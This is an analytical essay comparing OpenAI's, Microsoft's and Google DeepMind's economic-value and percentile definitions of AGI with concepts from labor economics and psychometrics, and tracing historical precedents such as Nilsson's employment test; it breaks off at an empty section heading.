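# Economic-value and human-percentile definitions of AGI at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

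## What are the three definitions, and what would count as borrowing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability at roughly the human level or above, though people disagree about the exact definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who wanted machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

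Neither description contains anything to measure, but three later definitions, from companies that build or finance such systems, seem to. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly named a sum of money, and Google DeepMind's definition ranks systems by percentiles. Some of the vocabulary resembles that of labor economics and some resembles that of psychological testing, which may or may not mean that anyone borrowed from those fields.

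### The three definitions

OpenAI published its charter, which is unsigned, in April 2018. Its mission statement says that OpenAI exists to make sure that everyone gains from AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One promise in the charter depends on the term. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition on April 10 but explained it in terms of intelligence rather than economic value, as a wish to make machines "smarter than people". OpenAI's founders Brockman and Sutskever changed "highly autonomous systems" to "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019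 blog post. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the mission without defining AGI.

The public learned of the profit clause second-hand in December 2024, when the technology news site The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) reproduces the key passage, which says OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The parties needed to know when this had happened because AGI would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. An earlier contract, from 2019, had used nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition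 of AGI was just revealed* (2026). It is less clear whether the profit figure replaced those words or was added to them. The figure stands alone in the passage Willison reproduces, but The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes The Information's report, describes it as an addition to a requirement that systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

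Levels of AGI is a research taxonomy. Morris and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind, including Legg, drafted it in 2023 and published it at a machine learning conference the following year. They wanted "a common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress". The scheme grades a system by its performance and by its generality, the range of tasks over which it performs that well. Morris and colleagues think the "Competent" grade fits most earlier notions of AGI. It requires a system to reach "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" on most cognitive tasks. Skilled adults are people who already have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Levels of AGI places OpenAI's charter definition two grades higher, at the 99th percentile, which suggests that Morris and colleagues took "outperform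 humans" to mean outperforming nearly all of them.

The definitions also differ in how they treat capability (what a system could do if someone used it) and deployment (what it does in actual use).

| | What it counts | Human comparison | Capability or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | Work, by economic value | "Humans", not further specified | Unstated; Morris and colleagues think it implies deployment |
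| Profit clause | Dollars of profit | None in the passage Willison reproduces | Ability to generate the profit |
| Levels of AGI | Rank on each task, and range of tasks | Adults who have the skill | Capability, explicitly |

### Why the source matters

Some critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, argue that the pursuit of AGI inherits assumptions from intelligence testing and, further back, from eugenics. Others see AGI as a business target presented as a scientific one. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) treats AGI as "a driver of continued investment and enterprise sales" and as a tool for marketing and recruitment. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* describes AGI as a former scientific milestone that has become "a bargaining chip in a contract between two tech giants".

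These readings are compatible in principle, since a company could pick a definition for commercial reasons and still take its content from an established science. But the source affects which objections have force. If a definition comes from mental testing, it is open to the usual objections about whom the test's makers sampled and how well a score predicts ability outside the test. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that tests from psychology may lack validity for computers, meaning that the tests may not resemble real tasks or may not measure what they are supposed to measure. If a definition comes from labor economics, the natural objection is that pay is a poor guide to what work is worth, since parents, for example, earn no wage for looking after their children at home.

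A definition that comes from neither field escapes both sets of objections, but it lacks the procedures an established discipline has for settling disputes about its measurements. Those disputes are left to whoever has the authority to decide them. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. As The Decoder pointed out, they did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply.

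### The vocabulary of labor economics

Labor economics is the study of work, pay and employment. Its basic unit here is the task, a single kind of work activity. An occupation is a set of tasks that one kind of worker does.

At a hotel's front desk, checking in guests and answering the telephone are tasks, while hotel desk clerk is an occupation. If the hotel employs ten clerks at $36,000 a year each, their wage bill, or total pay, is $360,000. Economists often use the wage bill to measure the economic weight of a kind of work because it records what employers pay to have the work done. If the clerks spend a quarter of their hours on check-ins, splitting the wage bill in proportion to hours gives that task a weight of $90,000. A machine that beats the clerks only at check-ins would outperform people at a quarter of the work by value, but it could not do any clerk's whole job. Researchers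 can attempt the same calculation for the whole United States by combining pay statistics with O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

The choice between tasks and occupations can matter a great deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on the full automation of labor, which the survey described in terms of occupations, only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as evidence of how strongly the framing of a question affects forecasts. A definition of AGI based on "work"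 therefore has to specify the unit in which work is counted.

### The vocabulary of psychometrics

Psychometrics is the science of psychological measurement, best known for tests of ability and attainment. A school reading test is enough to introduce the terms.

The publisher of such a test first fixes the questions, the instructions and the time limit. It then gives the test to a sample of, say, 2,000 nine-year-olds, chosen to resemble the country's nine-year-olds as a whole. Those children are the norm group. Norming is the exercise of testing them under standard conditions, so that teachers can rank later scores against theirs. The rank is a percentile, the percentage of the norm group that a given score exceeds:

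percentile = 100 × (members of the norm group with a lower score) ÷ (size of the norm group)

If 1,400 of the 2,000 children scored below 41, a girl who scores 41 is at the 70th percentile. If the publisher had normed the test on eleven-year-olds instead, the same score might put her at the 35th, even though she would read just as well. A percentile therefore means nothing until someone specifies the comparison group, and its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents that group.

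Ranking a score among people in this way is norm-referenced scoring. The alternative is criterion-referenced scoring, which measures a performance against a stated standard. In a driving test, for example, the examiner checks whether the candidate can park, signal and give way, regardless of how other candidates do. Every candidate could pass, but the members of a norm group cannot all score above the group's own median. A child at the 70th percentile may read badly if most children in the norm group do, so a percentile doesn't show whether someone meets a standard. Passing a driving test likewise doesn't show whether someone drives better than other people.

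### Three tests of borrowing

Saying that a definition borrows from a discipline could mean that its authors acknowledge the borrowing, that it uses the discipline's concepts, or that it uses the discipline's method. Each of these requires different evidence, and one may be true of a definition without the others being true.

**Acknowledgement** would count as evidence of borrowing, whether the writers cite the source in the text or name it elsewhere, such as in an interview. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, is a clear case. Sarma and colleagues report that it is openly based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human cognition into broad abilities, and that it adapts existing psychological test batteries for use on AI. An acknowledgement can also point to a third field. When Morris and colleagues explain why AGI should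 have levels, they cite the engineering scale for grading self-driving cars as a precedent. A missing acknowledgement is weaker evidence against borrowing than a citation is for it, because people absorb ideas without noting where they found them, and readers don't expect a company charter to cite its sources.

One test of borrowing is whether the definition uses the discipline's concepts, under whatever name, in roughly the discipline's sense. Shared words don't settle this. Pediatricians plot children's heights in percentiles, and engineers report the 99th percentile of a website's response time, but neither group is practising psychometrics. Similarly, a manager might call work "economically valuable" without knowing any labor economics. A definition would pass the test if, for example, it specified a group of people against whom to rank a score, or a set of tasks weighted by their pay.

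A definition borrows a field's **method** if a practitioner would recognise the procedure. A labor economist would look for a list of tasks or occupations, a weight for each, and a rule for adding them up. If the threshold is "most" work, the tasks at which the system beats people must carry more than half of the total weight. A psychometrician would look for the test behind a percentile, the population, the sample drawn from it, the testing conditions, and the table that converts scores into ranks. This criterion matters most in practice, because two people who independently follow the same procedure on the same system should get roughly the same answer.

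A claim can use a discipline's concepts without its method. For example, a firm might advertise translation software "at the 90th percentile of professional translators" because two managers read some of its output, thought it better than most translations they had paid for, and put a number on that impression. The claim passes the test of concepts, because it has a reference group and a rank within that group, both in more or less the psychometrician's sense. The managers may be right, but the firm never tested any translators, so it has no scores to rank the software against, and an outsider could not tell whether the figure should be 90 or 60. To pass the test of method, the firm would have to choose a set of texts, recruit a representative sample of translators, give the people and the software the same instructions and time, and have graders mark the results without knowing who or what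 produced them.

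## What does "most economically valuable work" mean?

OpenAI's charter doesn't explain the words in its definition of AGI, but the definition has stayed in use. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Franzen (2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*) quoted the 2018 wording as the company's long-sought goal. At the same launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Earlier that year, commentators had disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met the charter definition. Ajeya Cotra, who thought it didn't, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people easily interpret phrases like "virtually all" in "massively different ways".

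The same is true of nearly every word in the charter definition, and some of the choices decide whether a given system passes.

### "Highly autonomous systems"

On a modest reading, a system is autonomous if it can finish an assigned task without step-by-step help. A more demanding reading also requires it to work out which tasks need doing, as a manager does. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* takes autonomy to mean that the system needs no help. A program that drafts better contracts than a lawyer, but only when a lawyer writes the instructions and checks the result, would fail on either reading. "Highly" implies that autonomy comes in degrees, but the charter gives no cutoff. The 2019 variant, "automated systems", may have required less, since a car wash, for example, is automated but not autonomous.

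The charter refers to "systems", but a post by OpenAI (2024) about its corporate structure defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system". If the plural is meant literally, one program for bookkeeping, another for reading X-rays and hundreds of others could together meet the definition, even if none could do another's job. Such a collection would hardly be "general", but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that OpenAI's definition, unlike many others, does not explicitly emphasize generality. The singular seems to require one system with the whole range of abilities, although a company could put a single interface in front of many specialized programs and call the result one system. It would be a mistake to read much into the change, because in the same post OpenAI described its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system".

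### "Outperform humans"

A system can outperform a person in quality, speed or cost, but it often does better on one and worse on another. Suppose a translator takes two days over a document and charges $200, while a program takes a minute, costs a few cents and makes slightly more mistakes. A publisher of novels might still hire the translator, but a shop with 10,000 product descriptions would probably use the program.

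One way to combine the three is to look at what an employer would choose. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd proposes that a system meets the charter definition only if employers would rather hire it than a person for nearly every job. An advantage of this reading is that employers make such choices all the time, so the choices can be observed. It also means that a system could fail one year and pass the next because its operator had halved the price.

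The charter doesn't specify which humans the system must beat, and readings range from the median human to all humans. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*, Altman described AGI to the New Yorker as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". Morris and colleagues put the charter definition at the 99th percentile. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a newsletter essay critical of the whole concept of AGI, inserts "all" before "humans" when discussing the charter definition.

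Even a "median" human has to be the median of a specified group. The median adult cannot perform surgery, so a system that matched the median adult at surgery would be useless to a hospital. Todd similarly argues that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. Altman's qualification, "that you could hire", may also limit the comparison to people an employer would consider for the job. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) adds that people differ in education and in the tools they have, so "human" performance has no fixed level. For example, an accountant with a spreadsheet is much harder to match than one with a pencil.

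No member of any comparison group could meet the definition, because nobody can do most of the jobs in an economy. The system has to beat accountants at accounting, pilots at flying and so on through the workforce, which is a much broader achievement than matching one capable person. *A Definition of AGI* makes this distinction explicitly and uses "human-level AI" rather than an economy-wide standard.

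### "Most"

"Most" ordinarily means more than half, though people often read it as something higher. Todd's version has "almost any job". Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, recalls, with some uncertainty, that OpenAI once suggested a figure of 80%. But the unit can matter more than the fraction. Consider an economy with 100 workers in three occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
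|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Clerks | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million |
| Managers | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| All | 100 | | $6.6 million |

System A outperforms the clerks and the managers but not the care workers. The clerks and managers are 40% of the workforce and receive $4.8 million of the $6.6 million wage bill, or 73%. System B outperforms only the care workers, who are 60% of the workforce and receive 27% of the pay. Only System B passes if "most" refers to workers, and only System A passes if it refers to pay. Counting hours gives the same result as counting workers if everyone works the same number of hours.

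The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" can be read in two ways. It could mean work that carries most of the economic value. It could also mean most of the work that has any economic value, which would exclude hobbies and pointless activity but count every remaining job equally.

Counting tasks instead of jobs changes the result again. Suppose System A does badly at a tenth of every clerk's and manager's work, measured by value, such as calming an angry customer in person. It then outperforms people at tasks worth about 65% of the wage bill, so it passes if tasks are weighted by pay. But it cannot do any job from start to finish, so it scores zero if only whole jobs count.

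All of these counts have the same form:

share of work = weight of the work the system does better than people ÷ weight of all work

Majumdar proves more generally that if a system does well at some tasks and badly at others, it will always count as AGI under one weighting of the tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. Nobody would propose weights that extreme, but in the three-job economy, switching between headcount and pay is enough to reverse the verdict, and both are ordinary ways of measuring work.

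### "Economically valuable"

Pay is only one measure of value. Suppose a care worker earns $15 an hour from an agency, the agency charges the client's family $28, and the family would have paid up to $40. The hour is worth $15 by its wage, $28 by its price and $40 by its benefit to the family. A definition based on wages gives little weight to work whose benefit far exceeds its pay.

Pay may also overstate what some people contribute. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) separates creating value from capturing it, because a firm can raise revenue by exploiting market power or leaving others to bear its costs. If the managers in the example earn $300,000 partly because they set their own salaries, System A gets credit for the extra pay too.

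Wages also miss unpaid care. If 20 people who look after relatives full time without pay were added to the example, their work would add nothing to the total measured by wages. If their work were valued at what care workers earn, total value would rise to $7.2 million, System A's share would fall from 73% to 67%, and System B's would rise from 27% to 33%, assuming that B is as good at family care as at paid care. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of AGI definitions, objects more broadly that OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work assumes other work matters less, which is a value judgment.

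In November 2026, OpenAI published LifeVal, which tests tasks outside paid employment, such as finding childcare, dealing with government services and managing household money. OpenAI's statement presents such help as part of making AGI benefit everyone, which is the second half of the charter's mission statement and does not change the charter's definition of AGI. 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), the Chinese news article that quotes the statement, nonetheless calls LifeVal a new standard for AGI.

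Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They concede that economic value may reflect these abilities indirectly, since creativity can produce books and films and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company, but they doubt that it captures them fully. This objection is serious if the definition is meant to define intelligence, but much weaker if it is meant to describe AI that would transform the economy.

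### What happens when prices fall

Wages and prices also change, and a successful AI system would help change them. Suppose System A goes on sale and the price of clerical and managerial work falls by 90%, so that work that used to cost $4.8 million now costs $480,000. Care work still costs $1.8 million, so the total is $2.28 million, and A's share of it is 0.48 ÷ 2.28, or about 21%. Although A's abilities haven't changed, it met a threshold of half the value when it was released and stopped meeting it once the price had fallen by more than 62.5%.

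This assumes that employers buy the same amount of work as before. They would probably buy more at the much lower price, but they would have to buy 3.75 times as much to bring A's share back to half.

A value-weighted threshold can therefore move further away as AI improves. As machines take over more work, that work tends to become cheaper, and more of the remaining value lies in whatever they still do badly. Togelius (2024) argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that work which machines do better "will simply cease to be so economically valuable" and that people will move on to other things, as they did when most of them stopped farming. AI Snake Oil likewise argues that "humans are a moving target".

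Togelius's conclusion that AGI is a useless concept seems too strong, because his argument depends on people having other work to move on to. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, and in the long run wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work (Restrepo 2025). A system that could do everything would be able to do 100% of the work by value, whatever the prices. The threshold recedes only for systems that do part of the work, but a definition that requires only "most" of the work sets its threshold among those systems.

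The obvious remedy is to fix prices at a base year, as statisticians do to measure economic growth without inflation. With weights from the year before its release, System A would stay at 73% however cheap its work became. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, ParrotRobot prefers current values, so that AI would have to do more than half of the valuable work even after the economy had adjusted. More than half of England's workers were once in agriculture, but it would be odd to say today that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A commenter called robo objected that someone in 1800 who judged mechanized farming by its small share of the 2025 economy would conclude that it hardly mattered. ParrotRobot replied that fixed weights would allow "AGI" to arrive through fifty years of gradually improving software, without anyone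 feeling that it had.

Both have a point, but a threshold that has to be checked should probably stay fixed, which favors a base year, though the charter doesn't name one. The year has to be recent, because a combine harvester would come close to passing with weights from 1800, and the definition would need a rule for jobs that didn't exist in the base year. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, mentions a threshold of this kind from forecasting research: AI that could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it.

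### "Work"

Much paid work is physical. In the three-job example, care workers lift, wash and dress people. If "work" includes only what can be done at a computer, and care work counts as wholly physical, care workers are left out of the calculation. System A then outperforms people at 100% of the work, measured by either headcount or pay, even though its abilities haven't improved.

Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably didn't mean to include physical labor, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the definition in 2018, while it was still doing robotics research. The definition's wording also doesn't exclude physical labor. However, the field as a whole did move away from including physical tasks. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, early conceptions of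 AGI included activities like making coffee or fixing a car, and most researchers adopted narrower definitions as robotics lagged behind computing.

*Unsocial Intelligence* treats the choice to leave out physical tasks as another value judgment, since it ranks mental work above manual work. Setting two thresholds can avoid this ranking. Todd's first is AI that does most economically important remote work, which Todd expects to generate huge revenues. The second is AI that does most economically important tasks, including robotic manipulation, which Todd expects to make humans economically obsolete.

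### Does the AI have to be in use?

Morris and colleagues also object that defining AGI by economic value seems to require deployment. A system might be technically able to do a great deal of valuable work and still produce no value, because the law forbids its use or customers don't want it.

A distinction in "Levels of AGI" itself offers a possible reply. The paper contrasts AI that has reached some level of labor substitution, which requires deployment, with AI that is "capable of substituting for labor", which doesn't. "Outperform" in the charter can refer to capability alone, just as a chess program outperforms a grandmaster whether or not anyone enters it in a tournament. On this reading, "economically valuable" only identifies the work on which to compare people and machines, and the machine needn't have earned anything. This seems at least as natural as the deployment reading, and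 GDPval, OpenAI's later benchmark of professional tasks, follows it.

AI Snake Oil takes the objection further, arguing that the charter definition describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. It therefore calls it "a category error" to test a system in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, and the essay argues that society shouldn't and won't.

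Giving the AI and a human researcher the same permissions, at least hypothetically, answers part of this objection, since the human would also do badly without permission to run trials. It is harder to dismiss the essay's further claim that until AI is in use everywhere, nobody will know whether a system could do these jobs even in theory, because no simulation is messy enough to stand in for the real world. Jobs involve colleagues, changing instructions and knowledge that nobody has written down. If this is right, the capability reading keeps the definition meaningful, but the definition remains very hard to verify without the deployment that this reading was supposed to make unnecessary.

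Employment figures also would not show whether AI had met the charter definition in the capability sense, because many people could still have jobs if it had. *What will remain for people to do* argues that paid human work could survive even if AI were more productive at every useful task. People might keep the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest, leaving machines to concentrate on the others. Customers might prefer a human for some services, and society might insist on human judgment in moral decisions. Restrepo likewise expects that some work not essential to growth may be left exclusively to humans.

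### How usable is the definition?

Aguilera Briones has scored the charter definition and several rivals on how well they would let independent evaluators decide whether a given system is AGI. On a scale of low, partial and high, the charter definition scored partial on all five criteria.

| Criterion | Why the rating is only partial |
|---|---|
| A usable test | Measurable in principle, but the boundaries of occupations are open, as is the choice between feasibility and adoption |
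| Generality | Requires breadth, but whoever applies the definition selects the occupations |
| Explicitness about autonomy | Mentions autonomy without a condition that anyone could verify |
| Comparison group | Workers in an occupation, with no percentile, cost or level of quality |
| Stability over time | No record of how the set of occupations would be reinterpreted as the economy changes |

Aguilera Briones alone devised the criteria, chose the definitions and did the scoring, and says that independent raters still need to test the method. The rating for the comparison group looks generous, because the charter mentions only "humans" and Aguilera Briones supplied the occupations. The other ratings fit the difficulties described above fairly well. None of the rival definitions scored high on every criterion.

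The paper also gives what it considers the strongest defense of economic definitions, which is that they tie an abstract debate to a measurable consequence that society cares about, the effect of AGI on work. Even AI Snake Oil grants that AI which outperformed all humans at most economically valuable work would be "unquestionably impactful". Aguilera Briones's main criticism is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace workers because it is cheap and runs at enormous scale, without matching their thinking, and it can match human thinking in areas where no labor market exists. The definition is therefore better suited to forecasting effects on employment than to measuring intelligence.

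In a planning document from February 2023, OpenAI also defined AGI in terms of intelligence, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and its About page still had the same words in November 2026. Toner lists this definition and the economic one side by side. The economic definition came first, in a charter almost five years older than the planning document, although Marcus presents it as a later redefinition. A system could meet one definition and not the other. A system with no robot body might be generally smarter than humans and still fail the charter definition, if physical labor counts as work and makes up most of it. A cheap and fairly mediocre system might pass the charter definition on cost without being smarter than the people it replaced.

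## Did the charter definition come from labor economics?

OpenAI's charter cites no source for its definition of AGI, so the evidence about its origin is circumstantial. The phrase "economically valuable work" sounds like an economist's, but by 2018 AI researchers had been comparing machines with workers for about seventy years, and some of their definitions come very close to the charter's.

### Jobs as a yardstick for machines

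In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing compared a machine with people doing one paid job. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of historical definitions, quotes his prediction that the ACE, a planned computer, could do "any job that could be done by a human computer" in a ten-thousandth of the time. A human computer was a person employed to do calculations.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, extended the comparison to all jobs in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), forecasting that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Simon's "any" is broader than the charter's "most", but his forecast requires machines only to do the work, not to do it better than people. Simon also had the strongest connection to economics of all the early AI researchers, and later won the Nobel prize in the subject. In his writings on automation,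 he distinguished what machines could do from what they could do profitably, and predicted that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. Later AI researchers repeated his forecast much more often than the economics behind it.

Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, also depends on usefulness. Gubrud stresses that such systems can "replace human brains in tasks" such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They needn't be conscious or have any ability that their application doesn't require. Gubrud expected computers to overtake brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec rather than an economist. The definition itself includes neither cost nor economic value. It does require AI to rival the brain in complexity and speed, which the charter doesn't.

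### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, turned the comparison into a test in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* According to *robo habilis*, a Foresight Institute blog post that quotes the article at length, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform to pass the "employment test". Until they can, the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

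Nilsson took the jobs from America's Job Bank, a website for vacancies that the US Department of Labor ran with state employment agencies. In slides for a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson described the job bank as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The 22 Nilsson printed as a sample include dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counselor.

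The list therefore came from an employment service, and Nilsson didn't add the weights an economist would probably have wanted. Each job counts once, regardless of how many people do it or what they earn. A machine that could do only a geographer's job would score the same as one that could do only a retail salesperson's, although the United States has millions of salespeople and very few geographers.

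Nilsson also relaxed the test so that machines needn't have taken the jobs, as long as people could automate them, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. This detail comes from *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The post's edited quotation from Nilsson refers to the potential to automate "economically important jobs", and the post uses the employment test as a provisional definition of AGI. To make the definition more exact, it suggests creating a standard list of such jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's license.

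Another sentence in Nilsson's article is even closer to the charter. Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), by twelve researchers including Goertzel, who had helped to popularize the term "AGI", quoted this as a practical goal for AGI research. "Tasks that humans perform for pay" is almost a paraphrase of "economically valuable work", and both sentences say "most". But Nilsson wrote "automated" where the charter has "outperform", and he was describing a consequence of human-level AI, not defining it. Adams and colleagues organized their plan for reaching the goal around theories of child development, with no reference to pay or employment statistics.

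Nilsson (1984) had already asked, in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, whether machines that could reason and perceive would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment. An AI researcher could evidently arrive at a definition based on paid work by worrying about jobs, without taking it from labor economics.

### Definitions written for surveys

People who survey experts about the future of AI need a definition, because the answers are useless if each respondent has something different in mind. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". According to the passage reproduced in *Evolving definitions of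 powerful AI*, they wanted a definition based on behavior, and they avoided existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these would associate the questionnaire with particular groups.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. It defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". "Better" is close to the charter's "outperform", but "every task" is much stricter than "most" work, and the charter has no equivalent of "more cheaply".

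*Human-Level AI* (2014), a page by the research group AI Impacts, where Grace worked, explains why cost matters. An AI that reproduces a person's abilities for ten billion dollars a year might be important for other reasons, but it wouldn't replace anyone in the labor market. To replace workers, an AI has to cost about as little as they do. The page also mentions "the economically valuable skills of a human" as a common requirement for human-level AI. This may be a precedent for OpenAI's phrase, but AI Impacts revised the page as late as 2022 and may have added the words after the charter appeared.

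| Definition or forecast | Work covered | Standard | Is cost a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Any work a man can do | Capable of doing it | No |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Usable where the work would otherwise need human intelligence | No |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Most tasks that people do for pay | Could be automated | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No |
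| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | No |

Every element of the charter definition except "highly autonomous" closely matches something in the table. Combining Nilsson's paid tasks with the word "better" from the 2016 survey would produce a sentence very close to OpenAI's.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey question even closer to the charter definition, but the survey took place in 2019, too late to be a source. It asked when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of "economically relevant" tasks better than the median human paid to do them in 2019. This wording specifies the fraction of tasks, the comparison group and the base year, all of which OpenAI had left open. The paper presents the question as similar to those in earlier surveys of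 AI experts, including the two in the table.

### Is there a link to OpenAI?

The resemblance doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI used these texts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls the charter an echo of Nilsson's idea but offers no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had encountered it. OpenAI says only that the charter reflects two years of refining its strategy, with feedback from many unnamed people inside and outside the company. The economic wording may have been fairly new. An earlier mission statement, published when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, promised to build safe AGI and spread its benefits widely but didn't define AGI.

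In February 2018, two months before the charter, OpenAI staff and outside researchers published a report on malicious uses of AI. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI were among the co-authors, as were Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, two of the five researchers who wrote the paper on the 2016 survey. It would be surprising if nobody at OpenAI knew the survey's definition, but that isn't evidence that anyone used it. If someone did, they dropped the cost condition.

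OpenAI's explanations of the definition refer to the field of AI, not to economics. When Brockman and Sutskever restated the definition in 2019, they traced the goal to the "founding vision" of AI and quoted the conjecture in the field's first proposal, from 1955, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company" but cited no economist.

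### What labor economists were doing

In the same years, labor economists were studying which tasks computers take over from people. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and make people more productive at non-routine tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems. They tested this by using the Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations to track the mix of tasks in the American economy over several decades. Driving a truck was one of their examples of non-routine work. The economist Susskind later argued that the distinction was no longer a good guide to the limits of automation, because it doesn't apply to the way new machines perform tasks.

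Daron Acemoglu and Autor built a general model of tasks in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). They assume that producing anything requires a range of tasks, each labeled with a number *i* between 0 and 1. Total output, Y, depends on how much of each task, y(i), gets done:

ln Y = ∫₀¹ ln y(i) di

Low-, medium- and high-skilled workers and machines can all contribute to a task. In slightly simplified notation:

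y(i) = a_L(i) l(i) + a_M(i) m(i) + a_H(i) h(i) + a_K(i) k(i)

Here l(i), m(i) and h(i) are the amounts of each type of labor used on task *i*, and k(i) is the amount of machine time. Each *a* is a productivity, so a_K(i) is how much of task *i* a machine completes in an hour. Because the contributions simply add up, an employer has no reason to mix them unless their costs are equal. It gives the whole task to whichever type of worker or machine, *f*, has the lowest cost per unit:

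cost per unit of task i = w_f ÷ a_f(i)

where w_f is the hourly wage, or for a machine, the hourly rent. A machine therefore takes over a task when its rent divided by its productivity is lower than the same ratio for every type of worker. Productivity alone doesn't decide the matter.

The model is also relevant to whether a threshold based on economic value becomes harder to reach as AI makes work cheaper. The formula for Y implies that buyers spend a constant share of their money on each task, so if the price of a task falls by 90%, they buy ten times as much of it. In that case, System A from the earlier example would keep its 73% share after the price cut instead of falling to 21%, which assumes that buyers purchase the same amount as before. Real buyers would probably purchase more, but less than ten times as much.

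### Why outperforming people doesn't mean replacing them

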